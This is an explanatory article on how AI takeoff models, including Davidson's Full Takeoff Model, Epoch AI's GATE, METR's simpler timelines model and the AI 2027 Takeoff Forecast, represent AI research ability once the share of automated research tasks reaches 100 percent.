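# How AI takeoff models represent research ability after AI research is fully automated

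## Why the share of automated tasks stops measuring progress at 100 percent

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some intellectual work as well as people to doing nearly all of it better. Researchers' estimates of how fast this could happen depend heavily on AI research. If AI systems can improve AI, each improvement strengthens the workforce that makes the next one, and progress may speed up. Several groups of economists and forecasters have modeled this feedback loop mathematically.

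The equations often start from the automated task fraction, which is the share of research tasks, weighted by importance, that AI can do in place of people. Companies have begun to publish figures close to this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

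The share of automated tasks cannot exceed 100 percent. At that point, called full automation, AI can do every task in AI research and a laboratory no longer needs human researchers. The AI researchers can still get faster or better at their work after that, and the laboratory can add more of them, but a model that tracks only the share of automated tasks cannot represent these changes.

### Splitting research into tasks

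Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a leading AI model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Task-based models use much finer divisions. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 categories of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the list. Without weights, fixing a typo would count as much as designing an experiment, and the share of tasks automated would mean little. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which also builds its Full Takeoff Model on a share of tasks, weights each cognitive task by the share of people's total 2020 earnings that came from doing it.

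Suppose a project takes a human researcher 100 hours, and AI can instantly do the tasks that took 90 of them. The researcher still needs 10 hours for the rest, so the project goes ten times faster, and improving AI on the tasks it already does can't speed it up further. In general, if AI instantly does a fraction f of the work, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people working with AI, with decisions that need human judgement replacing the part that cannot run in parallel.

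AI is never quite instantaneous. If it works s times as fast as a person, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/s), which gives these figures:

| Share of work AI does (f) | AI 10 times human speed | AI 1,000 times human speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Making the AI a hundred times faster less than doubles the speed of the project when 90 percent of the work is automated, but makes the project a hundred times faster when all of it is. At 100 percent, the automated share, f, drops out of the formula and the speed-up equals s.

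Real laboratories would reassign their researchers to the tasks AI can't yet do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that once AI does 95 percent of tasks, human researchers can move to the last 5 percent, which then get 20 times the effort they had before. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the standard formal model of this. Machines can do every task up to some cutoff, and people do the rest. A CES production function, a formula with an adjustable degree of substitution between inputs, combines the tasks so that a scarce one holds back total output.

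Tadepalli applies that framework to AI research, with computing power in the place of machines. Given L human researchers and unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research output cannot exceed

L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 no task can stand in for any other, and the limit is Amdahl's, L/(1 − f). At σ = 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI, automating 90 percent of tasks allows up to about 370 times the original output instead of ten. The economist Charles Jones leans towards the tighter kind of limit. Computers invert matrices at great speed, writes Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people must still decide which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of such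 weak links.

The height of the ceiling is debatable when automation is partial, but at full automation the ceiling disappears for any value of σ. Research output in Tadepalli's model then becomes L + X, where L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in units of one researcher. X depends on how much computing power the laboratory has for running AI researchers and how much useful work each unit of computing power yields. Both can keep growing after f, the share of automated tasks, reaches 1.

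Tadepalli lets the share of automated tasks approach 100 percent without ever reaching it, and still finds that growth in the work done per unit of computing power is the likelier obstacle. This growth was the weaker of the two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration in 80 percent of simulations that sampled the range of published estimates. The underlying data are noisy, but they suggest that the share of automated tasks may stop being the limiting factor some way before 100 percent.

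### From research labour to software progress

A task model yields an amount of research. To get from there to a rate of progress, most takeoff models borrow a growth law that Jones introduced in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a typical version. Write S for the level of AI software, L for research labour and C for experiment compute, which is the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Then, leaving out constants,

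research input R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent *a* sets how much labour counts relative to experiments. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.5, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute gives only about three times the research input.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, so ten times the research input at once produces less than ten times the progress. At λ = 0.6, again the median, it produces about four times the progress.

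The last exponent, β (beta), accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Those were some of the easier gains, and researchers can't make them again.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as a one-line equation: labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Put that into the growth law, hold experiment compute fixed, and the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(λa − β). Progress accelerates if λa is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden express the comparison as a single number, r = λa/β, the returns to software research. It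 is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the threshold for acceleration is 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent.)

In Eth and Davidson's toy model of this loop, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. This corresponds to an r of about 0.6. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. For real AI research, Davidson and Houlden estimate a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so either outcome is plausible.

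Many of the same models also use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It has grown roughly tenfold a year. Because it can keep rising after AI reaches human level, it is a convenient single scale of AI capability.

The automated task fraction affects the growth law only through L, by limiting how much of the labour machines can supply, and at 100 percent that limit no longer applies.

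### Three laboratories at 100 percent

Take a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and three ways of replacing all of them:

| Laboratory | AI researchers | Speed of each | Quality of each | Task fraction | Researcher-years of work per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | human | same as the person replaced | 100% | 1,000 |
| B | 30,000 | 30 times human | same as the person replaced | 100% | 900,000 |
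| C | 30,000 | 30 times human | equal to the best person | 100% | 900,000 |

Laboratory B does 900 times as much work as laboratory A, although both score 100 percent. Laboratory B matches Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), the fully automated researcher whose arrival starts their simulation. They had to specify the 30 copies and the 30-fold speed because full automation alone does not determine the amount of labour. They say full automation could increase labour anywhere from 10-fold to 100,000-fold, and that AI would pass through the whole range as it improved.

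Both ends of that range are plausible. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first systems able to do everything will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. But Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

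More labour also does not produce a proportional increase in progress. Laboratory B has the same experiment compute as laboratory A, and its researchers get in one another's way. Davidson and Houlden estimate that ASARA would initially speed up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Estimates of how much extra labour speeds up progress differ even for much smaller gains. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers did their work about five times faster. Anthropic's own estimate implied that they would have to work nearer forty times faster to double it.

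### What the fraction leaves out

Laboratories A and B differ in number, which is how many AI researchers work at the same time, and in serial speed, which is how much faster than a human each one gets through a chain of dependent steps. The figure of 900 comes from multiplying 30 by 30, but number and serial speed are different resources. If a problem has thirty steps and each needs the result of the one before, thirty copies at human speed finish no sooner than one would, while one copy at thirty times human speed finishes in a thirtieth of the time. Neither advantage does much to shorten a three-month training run, a length that Chan and colleagues describe as current.

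The number of AI copies that can run complicates this measure even below 100 percent. The *Takeoff speeds report* separates the tasks AI can perform from the tasks it can fully automate. An AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks would replace hardly anyone if there were only enough computing power to run one copy.

Laboratories B and C have the same number of researchers working at the same speed, so they count as having equal labour. They differ in research quality, which is how good each researcher's work is, regardless of speed or the number of researchers. Research quality includes research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from results. Davidson and Houlden expect a researcher at the level of the best human to be worth much more than 30 average ones. Tadepalli questions whether more researchers can always make up for lower quality. The standard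 growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

A task fraction cannot show how well AI does a task, because it counts each task only as one AI can or cannot do. Tadepalli's model counts better work on an already automated task as greater efficiency, as if doing the task superbly were the same as doing it adequately with fewer resources. Tadepalli concedes that this still treats quality as interchangeable with efficiency within each task, though that assumption is easier to accept there than for research as a whole. Ord similarly objects that models that measure AI purely by its efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and do not yet model an intelligence explosion. He treats these models as something like a lower bound, since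 AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent.

Some useful research may involve tasks that no person can do. Davidson's weighting gives such tasks zero weight because nobody earned anything from them in 2020. Trammell and Korinek argue that new jobs would not keep people ahead of machines indefinitely, because human capabilities are finite and machines that replicate all of them can also do any new human task. This argument tells us little about tasks beyond human ability. Their review also describes a suggestion by Agrawal and co-authors that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. A large AI system might be able to do so, but the resulting discoveries would not raise a share of automated tasks that is already at 100 percent.

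Running a model past full automation requires a variable to replace the task fraction, but there is little evidence about which one to choose. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, say the most uncertain relationship in the loop is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. A modeller who counts only copies and speed will treat laboratories B and C as identical. Including quality requires putting a value on researchers better than any human, and the record of human research offers no direct guide to that value.

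## Extending the task framework past full automation

A task-based model can extend past full automation by letting the amount of AI work on each task keep growing after the share of automated tasks reaches 100 percent. For example, a laboratory could increase the number of AI workers on a task from a thousand to a million. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took this approach in 2023, and Epoch AI developed it further in 2025. In February 2026, METR published a much smaller model in which the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

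One advantage of this approach is that economists already use task models to explain past growth. Davidson, who had studied most mainstream growth models before writing the *Takeoff speeds report*, found none more promising, and thinks a version with bottlenecks can attribute a good part of the last 150 years' growth to automation. On this view, AI continues a historical process at a much faster pace. A modeller who assumes that one superhuman researcher is worth a thousand ordinary ones has no historical record to check that number against. A task model can avoid this assumption by counting only how many human-equivalent workers the available computers can run after full automation. If smarter AI researchers turn out to be worth more than that, the model will underestimate the speed of takeoff.

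Task models are also continuous. AI takes over tasks one after another as effective compute rises, with no jump when it takes over the last one. Takeoff can still be fast. In the abstract that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to perform 20 percent of them. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, a laboratory would need four years to close that gap. Davidson would not have been surprised by a tenfold gap, which would take one year, or a hundred-millionfold gap, which would take eight.

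### The Full Takeoff Model

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, with AI doing a growing share of the tasks. Better hardware and software increase effective compute, which trains more capable AI and runs more copies of it.

Effective compute therefore determines both which tasks AI can perform and how many of them it can fully automate. Davidson counts AI as able to perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it for that task within a year. He expects when AI software research is automated to depend more on AI's capability than on the number of copies, because the field employs relatively few people. By the time AI is capable enough for the last task, there will usually be enough computing power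 to run far more AI researchers than there were human ones.

Davidson mainly measures takeoff by the time between AI that could fully automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could fully automate all of them. The simulations gave a median of 3.6 years, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in 2045. Davidson uses AGI to mean AI that can do virtually every cognitive task. The forecast is old, but the method does not depend on it.

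This measure ends at 100 percent, and Davidson supplements it with two that do not. One is the number of AGIs that the world's computers could run. Davidson takes 10 billion as the point at which AI systems' collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's, and in the simulations it usually comes less than two years after the first AGI. The other is cognitive output, which measures how many remote human workers would produce the same value as people and AI together. In the simplest version of the model, leaving out a constant,

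cognitive output = L^(1 − f) × C^f

where L is the number of people, C is the amount of AI labour that effective compute can supply and f is the share of tasks automated. With 1,000 people and enough computing power for a million AI workers, output is about 32,000 at 50 percent automation, 500,000 at 90 percent and a million at 100 percent. After that, L drops out and output doubles whenever effective compute doubles.

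Davidson prefers these measures to economic output because a shortage of buildings and machines could hide what AI can do. In the full model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed.

### Davidson's estimate of what happens next

Davidson roughly estimates how fast software might improve after full automation. If 20,000 good researchers work on AI software today and double its efficiency every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson multiplies the research needed per doubling by 100, to 4 million researcher-years, because researchers will have used up the easier ideas by the time AGI arrives.

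Suppose that training AGI took 10^32 operations over four months, that running one copy takes 10^16 operations a second, and that the developer uses a tenth of the training computers to run AI researchers. Those computers could run 100 million researchers. Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month, although dividing 4 million by 100 million gives closer to two weeks. The result depends heavily on how much computation it took to train AGI. If training had taken 10^36 operations and each copy still took the same computation to run, a tenth of the computers would support 10,000 times as many researchers. Davidson warns that at such speeds, the need to run experiments could become the limit.

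Later doublings come faster if r, the returns to software research, is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. Davidson's central value is 1.25, based on limited evidence. Training efficiency on one image-recognition benchmark suggested 2.5, which Davidson halved because progress on a well-measured benchmark is probably faster than progress towards AGI. The model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its physical limits. If r starts at 2 and the limit is six orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 after three orders of magnitude, and progress stops accelerating.

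Overall, Davidson thought a software-only singularity, in which software improvements alone make progress accelerate, was about 65 percent likely. If it happened, he expected it to last for two to three orders of magnitude of improvement. He also expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

The model represents the differences between AI and human researchers as a fixed multiplier. Davidson counts each AI researcher as 60 human ones: a factor of 10 for thinking up to a thousand times faster, 3 for working without sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. He considered another factor of 100, because every copy could be as productive as the best one, but left it out for research, arguing that human researchers are already close to the top. Because the multiplier is fixed, each later doubling of software efficiency counts as twice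 as many workers of unchanged quality.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, treats investment as a choice, whereas Davidson had to guess how fast spending would rise once companies and governments recognised AI's value. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, which slows its growth. Even so, *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the current level.

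The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. It reaches 1 at a level called T, the amount needed to train AI for every task, and stays there. A second equation keeps going:

digital workers on a task = computing power running the task ÷ computing power needed per worker

A digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. More training reduces the compute needed to run AI on difficult tasks, but only down to a fixed minimum for each task. Once the largest training run passes T, every task is at its minimum, and further training has no benefit in the equations. All later growth in AI labour comes from running more digital workers.

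The planner therefore stops training AI at full automation. In its guidance to users, Epoch AI cites this as one reason GATE is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. In reality, some valuable tasks may be beyond any human, and developers would have reason to keep training AI to do them.

A related limitation is that GATE uses effective compute as its only measure of algorithmic progress, so an improvement that lets existing work use less compute counts the same as one that makes new work possible. The GATE paper says the relationship between the two is too poorly understood to model them separately. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, partly because including it would often make growth so explosive that the planner's problem would be hard to solve. That omission probably makes the economic estimates too low.

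In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation and calls its numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The predictions are not Epoch AI's forecasts. In *GATE review*, outside reviewer Ben Golub adds that the model assumes a fixed degree of complementarity between human and AI labour, but AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may end up managing or replacing them. Golub thinks allowing for this could significantly change the predictions. It would most affect those for the years before full automation, when people still do some of the tasks.

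### Approaching 100 percent without reaching it

Thomas Kwa avoids the question of what happens at 100 percent in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model has eight parameters. The AI Futures Model, the more detailed forecasting model on which Kwa based it, has 33. With the last equation rearranged, the whole model is:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

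growth rate of S = research output × S^(−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute to research, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI becomes more capable.

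The first equation includes the number of people but not the number of AI workers. Kwa assumes that AI always finishes its tasks before people finish theirs, so the pace of research depends on how fast people work. People move to the tasks AI can't yet do, so human effort on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Kwa also assumes that no task can substitute for another, so the gain from automation equals the Amdahl's-law limit.

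The third equation lets the model run indefinitely. Its left side is the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't, which is 9 when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, 99 at 99 percent and 999 at 99.9 percent. The share f can't exceed 1, but this ratio rises as a power of effective compute, with no upper limit. The quantity 1/(1 − f) is always one more than the ratio, so it also grows without limit. The table shows the effect with v = 0.5 and α = 0.2, both within METR's ranges.

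| Share automated (f) | Human effort per remaining task, 1/(1 − f) | Effective compute, relative to 50% automation | Research output, relative to no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 81 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 9,800 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 million | 4.0 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 100 million | 6.3 |

Raising the fraction of tasks automated, f, from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies human effort per remaining task by ten, just as raising it from 90 to 99 percent does. The two steps also take similar improvements in AI, with the later step requiring about 100 times the effective compute and the earlier one about 120 times. At this stage, 1/(1 − f) keeps growing as before, even though a graph of f looks almost flat.

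In the median simulation, AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development in late 2032 (Kwa also gives mid-2032). By 2035, in most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software is a thousand to ten million times as efficient. Kwa concludes that existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if AI never fully automated research or developed superhuman research taste.

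Automation directly accounts for only a small part of that research output. Under Kwa's assumptions, computing power grows roughly a thousandfold between the start of 2026 and 2035. With ζ = 0.7, also within METR's ranges, this growth alone multiplies research output by about 125, while raising automation from 50 to 99.99 percent multiplies it by about 5.5. Kwa also finds that research output depends more on growth in computing power than on growth in labour. The figure of 300 to 3,000 is therefore weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips stays fixed.

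### How far the last fraction of a percent can be trusted

Kwa's assumption that AI is never the bottleneck becomes more likely to hold as the model runs. AI labour on each automated task grows roughly in proportion to effective compute, while in the example above human effort on each remaining task grows only as the square root of effective compute, so if AI labour per task starts out higher than human effort per task, it remains higher.

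The shape of the curve near 100 percent is harder to justify. Kwa argues that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. This is plausible, but nobody can yet test it, and Kwa doubts that even a test against past data is feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. A few tasks that are hard to automate could hold automation at 99 percent for years. The last tasks could also be automated together, as Davidson's discussion of partial automation suggests. Different jobs share many underlying tasks, and handing over only part of a job is awkward, so AI might take over most jobs at about the same time. If automation reached 100 percent, 1/(1 − f) would become infinite and Kwa's first equation would no longer apply.

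The automated share would also be difficult to measure. Even in Anthropic's list of 378 categories, the average category covers about 0.26 percent of the total, so the difference between 99.9 and 99.99 percent automation is about a third of one category. That difference changes human effort per remaining task tenfold in the model, but a laboratory would struggle to tell which of the two levels it had reached.

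The developers of the AI Futures Model welcomed Kwa's note but thought it gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research before 2040. They also doubted one of its main arguments, that uplift (how much AI already raises researchers' output) constrains forecasts better than the length of the tasks AI can complete. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's output.

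In the same exchange, Kwa showed how uplift might be used to make a forecast. He took AI at the start of 2026 to be worth having 1.6 times as many software engineers, which implies 37.5 percent automation, and assumed automation was at most 20 percent a year earlier. Extending that pace along the logistic curve gives 99 percent in late 2031. Kwa had taken the 1.6 from the AI Futures developers, who then corrected it to 1.8, and with that figure the same calculation gives early 2030. This small revision to one rough estimate moves the date by more than a year and a half, which supports the developers' doubts about how precise forecasts from uplift can be for now.

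The AI Futures developers also objected that Kwa's first equation would give unlimited progress if computing power were unlimited, even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa had already argued that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period, too little to affect the results much. The developers accepted this for Kwa's model, which covers automation only up to 99 percent. They said it doesn't hold in their own model, where AI can take over all coding and the supply of coding labour can then grow much further.

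### Quality above the human level

None of the three models has a variable for research quality that can keep rising above the human level. Davidson's model could represent higher quality only through the fixed multiplier on each AI worker. In GATE, a digital worker is by definition as productive as one person, and training AI beyond the level needed for every human task has no effect. In Kwa's model, AI contributes by freeing people from tasks, and how well it does them makes no difference. The laboratory in the previous section replaced its average researchers with AI as good as the best human. That gain in quality would have no effect in GATE, and none in Davidson's model unless the modeller changed the multiplier by hand.

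METR's note treats the early stages of research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the later stages. Kwa therefore regards the model as a forecast of timelines, or when AI will be able to do the research, and not of takeoff from there to superintelligence. He writes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

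## Assigning a progress multiplier to each superhuman milestone

A forecaster can also describe a few levels of AI ability and estimate how fast research would go at each one, without using the task fraction. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Three of their four milestones are at or beyond full automation, where the task fraction stays at 100 percent.

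The forecast estimates a progress multiplier for each milestone, meaning how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with human researchers alone. It also estimates how many years human researchers would need, without help from AI, to get from each milestone to the next. Dividing the human time by the multiplier gives the calendar time between milestones.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to next milestone | Calendar years to next milestone |
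|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | | |

The times are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterwards. Their resulting median date for ASI was April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to after 2100.

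### What the multiplier compares

A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. The project is the same in both cases and can't add much computing power in either. In the case without AI, researchers can still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, but they can't use AI to choose experiments, carry them out or improve the training process.

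The comparison uses the number of human researchers OpenBrain would have employed if AI had automated nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this baseline because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing the people AI had replaced. They admit that their rules are inelegant and invite suggestions for better ones.

The multiplier accounts for shortages of experiment compute but not for ideas getting harder to find, which instead lengthens the human-only times. In the standard growth law, the multiplier is the ratio of the research term, R^λ, with AI to the same term without AI, at the same level of software. β affects only how long the humans would take.

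### Defining the milestones

A company has a superhuman coder when 5 percent of its computing power could run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The speed refers to how long a task takes, not counting time spent waiting for experiments, so the AI need not think or type 30 times faster. An agent may be several copies of a model working together.

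A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements for the best human researcher's whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that in 2027 OpenBrain could run about 200,000 copies of such a model on 5 percent of its chips. They count these copies as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans, which is about 30 agents for each researcher they expect the company to have.

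A superintelligent AI researcher, or SIAR, keeps the 30-fold advantages in number and speed and also does higher-quality research. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the same company. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these leads by the value of each researcher's labour on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a lead means squaring the ratio between the two values. If the best researcher's labour is worth 8 times the median researcher's, a SIAR's labour is worth 64 times the best researcher's.

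ASI extends this to every cognitive task and compares AI with everyone in the profession. At each task, ASI's lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. The median AI researcher in the whole field is weaker than the median at a leading AI company, so ASI requires a larger lead in AI research too.

These definitions fix the number of copies and their speed at 30 and let only quality rise after the SAR. In practice, more efficient software would also let a company run more copies, but the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 don't include that gain.

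### Three estimates for the SAR

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 comes from a list of ways in which cheap, fast coding would help. Coding might go 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. Most of the gain would therefore come from using computing power better:

- concentrating chips on the most valuable project, which might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times
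- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times)
- testing more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times)

Copies of one model may share blind spots, which could reduce the multiplier by up to a fifth. Multiplying all the factors gives 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

They first estimated the SAR's multiplier in the same way. They started with the coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplied it by further gains in the design and choice of experiments, including a factor of 2 to 8 for better research taste from a greater quantity of thought and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for higher-quality taste. The result was 417, with a 90 percent range from 130 to 1,900.

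They set this figure aside because it felt too high and because two methods they trusted more gave answers close to 25. Some evidence also suggests that multiplying a long list of gains inflates the total. In a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland use for another estimate, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies guessed how much each of several such gains would speed up research. Their guesses typically multiplied to about 14, but when asked directly for the total, they said about 5. The gains probably overlap. For example, a laboratory that has already stopped its wasteful experiments has less to gain from making experiments smaller.

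The method's implausible result for the SAR is also a reason to doubt the coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this result suggests a lower number for the coder. However, they left out any help the coder would give with choosing experiments, which would raise the number.

#### Changing the workforce one step at a time

A different estimate starts with OpenBrain's human staff and turns them into SARs in four steps.

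| Change | Factor | Multiplier so far |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 53 |
| The copies are less diverse than people | about 0.5 | 26 |

Working 30 times faster gives a factor of only 7 because the number of chips stays the same. In each hour of their own working time, the researchers have a thirtieth as much computing power as before. Six AI safety researchers, polled informally, gave a median guess that they would work at 60 percent of their usual pace with a tenth of their usual compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because research at leading companies depends more on compute. They then extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute, and 30 times 22 percent is about 7. (Their stated formula gives 26 percent, which would make the factor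 nearly 8.) Lifland would have raised the factor to about 10 because AI doesn't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep 7.

The factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers comes from brainstorming what they could usefully do. They could plan each experiment more carefully, watch it as it runs, and work on theory and other subjects that need little computing power. The 90 percent range for this factor is 1.5 to 6.

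The factor for quality comes from a small survey, in which the median respondent thought a company would progress 6.25 times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best instead of its median. A real company's staff already includes some of the best, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only half of this gain on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. They call the last factor, for lost diversity, a wild guess, with a range of roughly 0.25 to 0.95. The whole calculation gives a multiplier of 26, with a 90 percent range from 8 to 139.

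#### Asking researchers for the total

The remaining estimate starts from the five employees' direct guesses, made in March 2024, about how fast overall AI progress would be at a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their guesses ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to 10 because about half of overall progress comes from growth in training compute, which the extra workers would not accelerate. Multiplying by the same 2.5 for quality gives 25. Their simulation gave 24, with a 90 percent range from 5 to 112.

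The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 and they disagree about the other factors. For 30 copies of each person at 30 times the speed, the step-by-step method gives 21 and the survey gives 10. The step-by-step method then roughly halves its total to account for reduced diversity. The survey method makes no such deduction, although its respondents imagined copies of many different people, whereas SARs would mostly be copies of one another. With the same deduction, the survey method would give about 12.

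Davidson and Houlden estimate a median speed-up of 8 for ASARA, which has the same number and speed. This is close to the survey's 10 and well below 21.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

A SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland square the value of one such gap. They use the survey's figure for research taste alone, 3.25, rather than its figure for research as a whole, 6.25, because they expect taste to matter more than engineering by then. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, and multiplying that by 25 gives the SIAR a progress multiplier of 250. Using 6.25 instead would have given a multiplier of almost 1,000.

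They measure the distance from SIAR to ASI in units of the jump from SAR to SIAR. Outdoing the whole field instead of one company takes a little less than one such jump. Extending the ability from AI research to every cognitive task takes about half a jump more, since they expect much of the skill to transfer. If each jump multiplies the pace by 10, the total of about 1.25 jumps multiplies it by about 18, which would raise SIAR's multiplier of 250 to roughly 4,400. However, they expect the returns to research to decline, so they reduce the factor of 18 to 8, which gives ASI a multiplier of 2,000.

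### How long people would take

To turn the multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland need to estimate how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, they relied on judgement. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, because forecasters have a poor record of guessing which skills will prove hardest for AI. If it is not, their overall median is four years. People might need two years to build new training environments, or about five if the missing skills took far more compute to train or required a scientific advance.

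The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a formula for diminishing returns. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of AI labour by the same amount, so equal gaps in ability on the logarithmic scale require equal multiples of cumulative research effort.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matching the company's median researcher arrives after 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and that people would need another 5 years to get from there to a SAR. Crossing that gap raises the total from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so it takes a factor of 1.5 squared, which is 2.25:

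15 × 2.25 − 15 = 18.75 years

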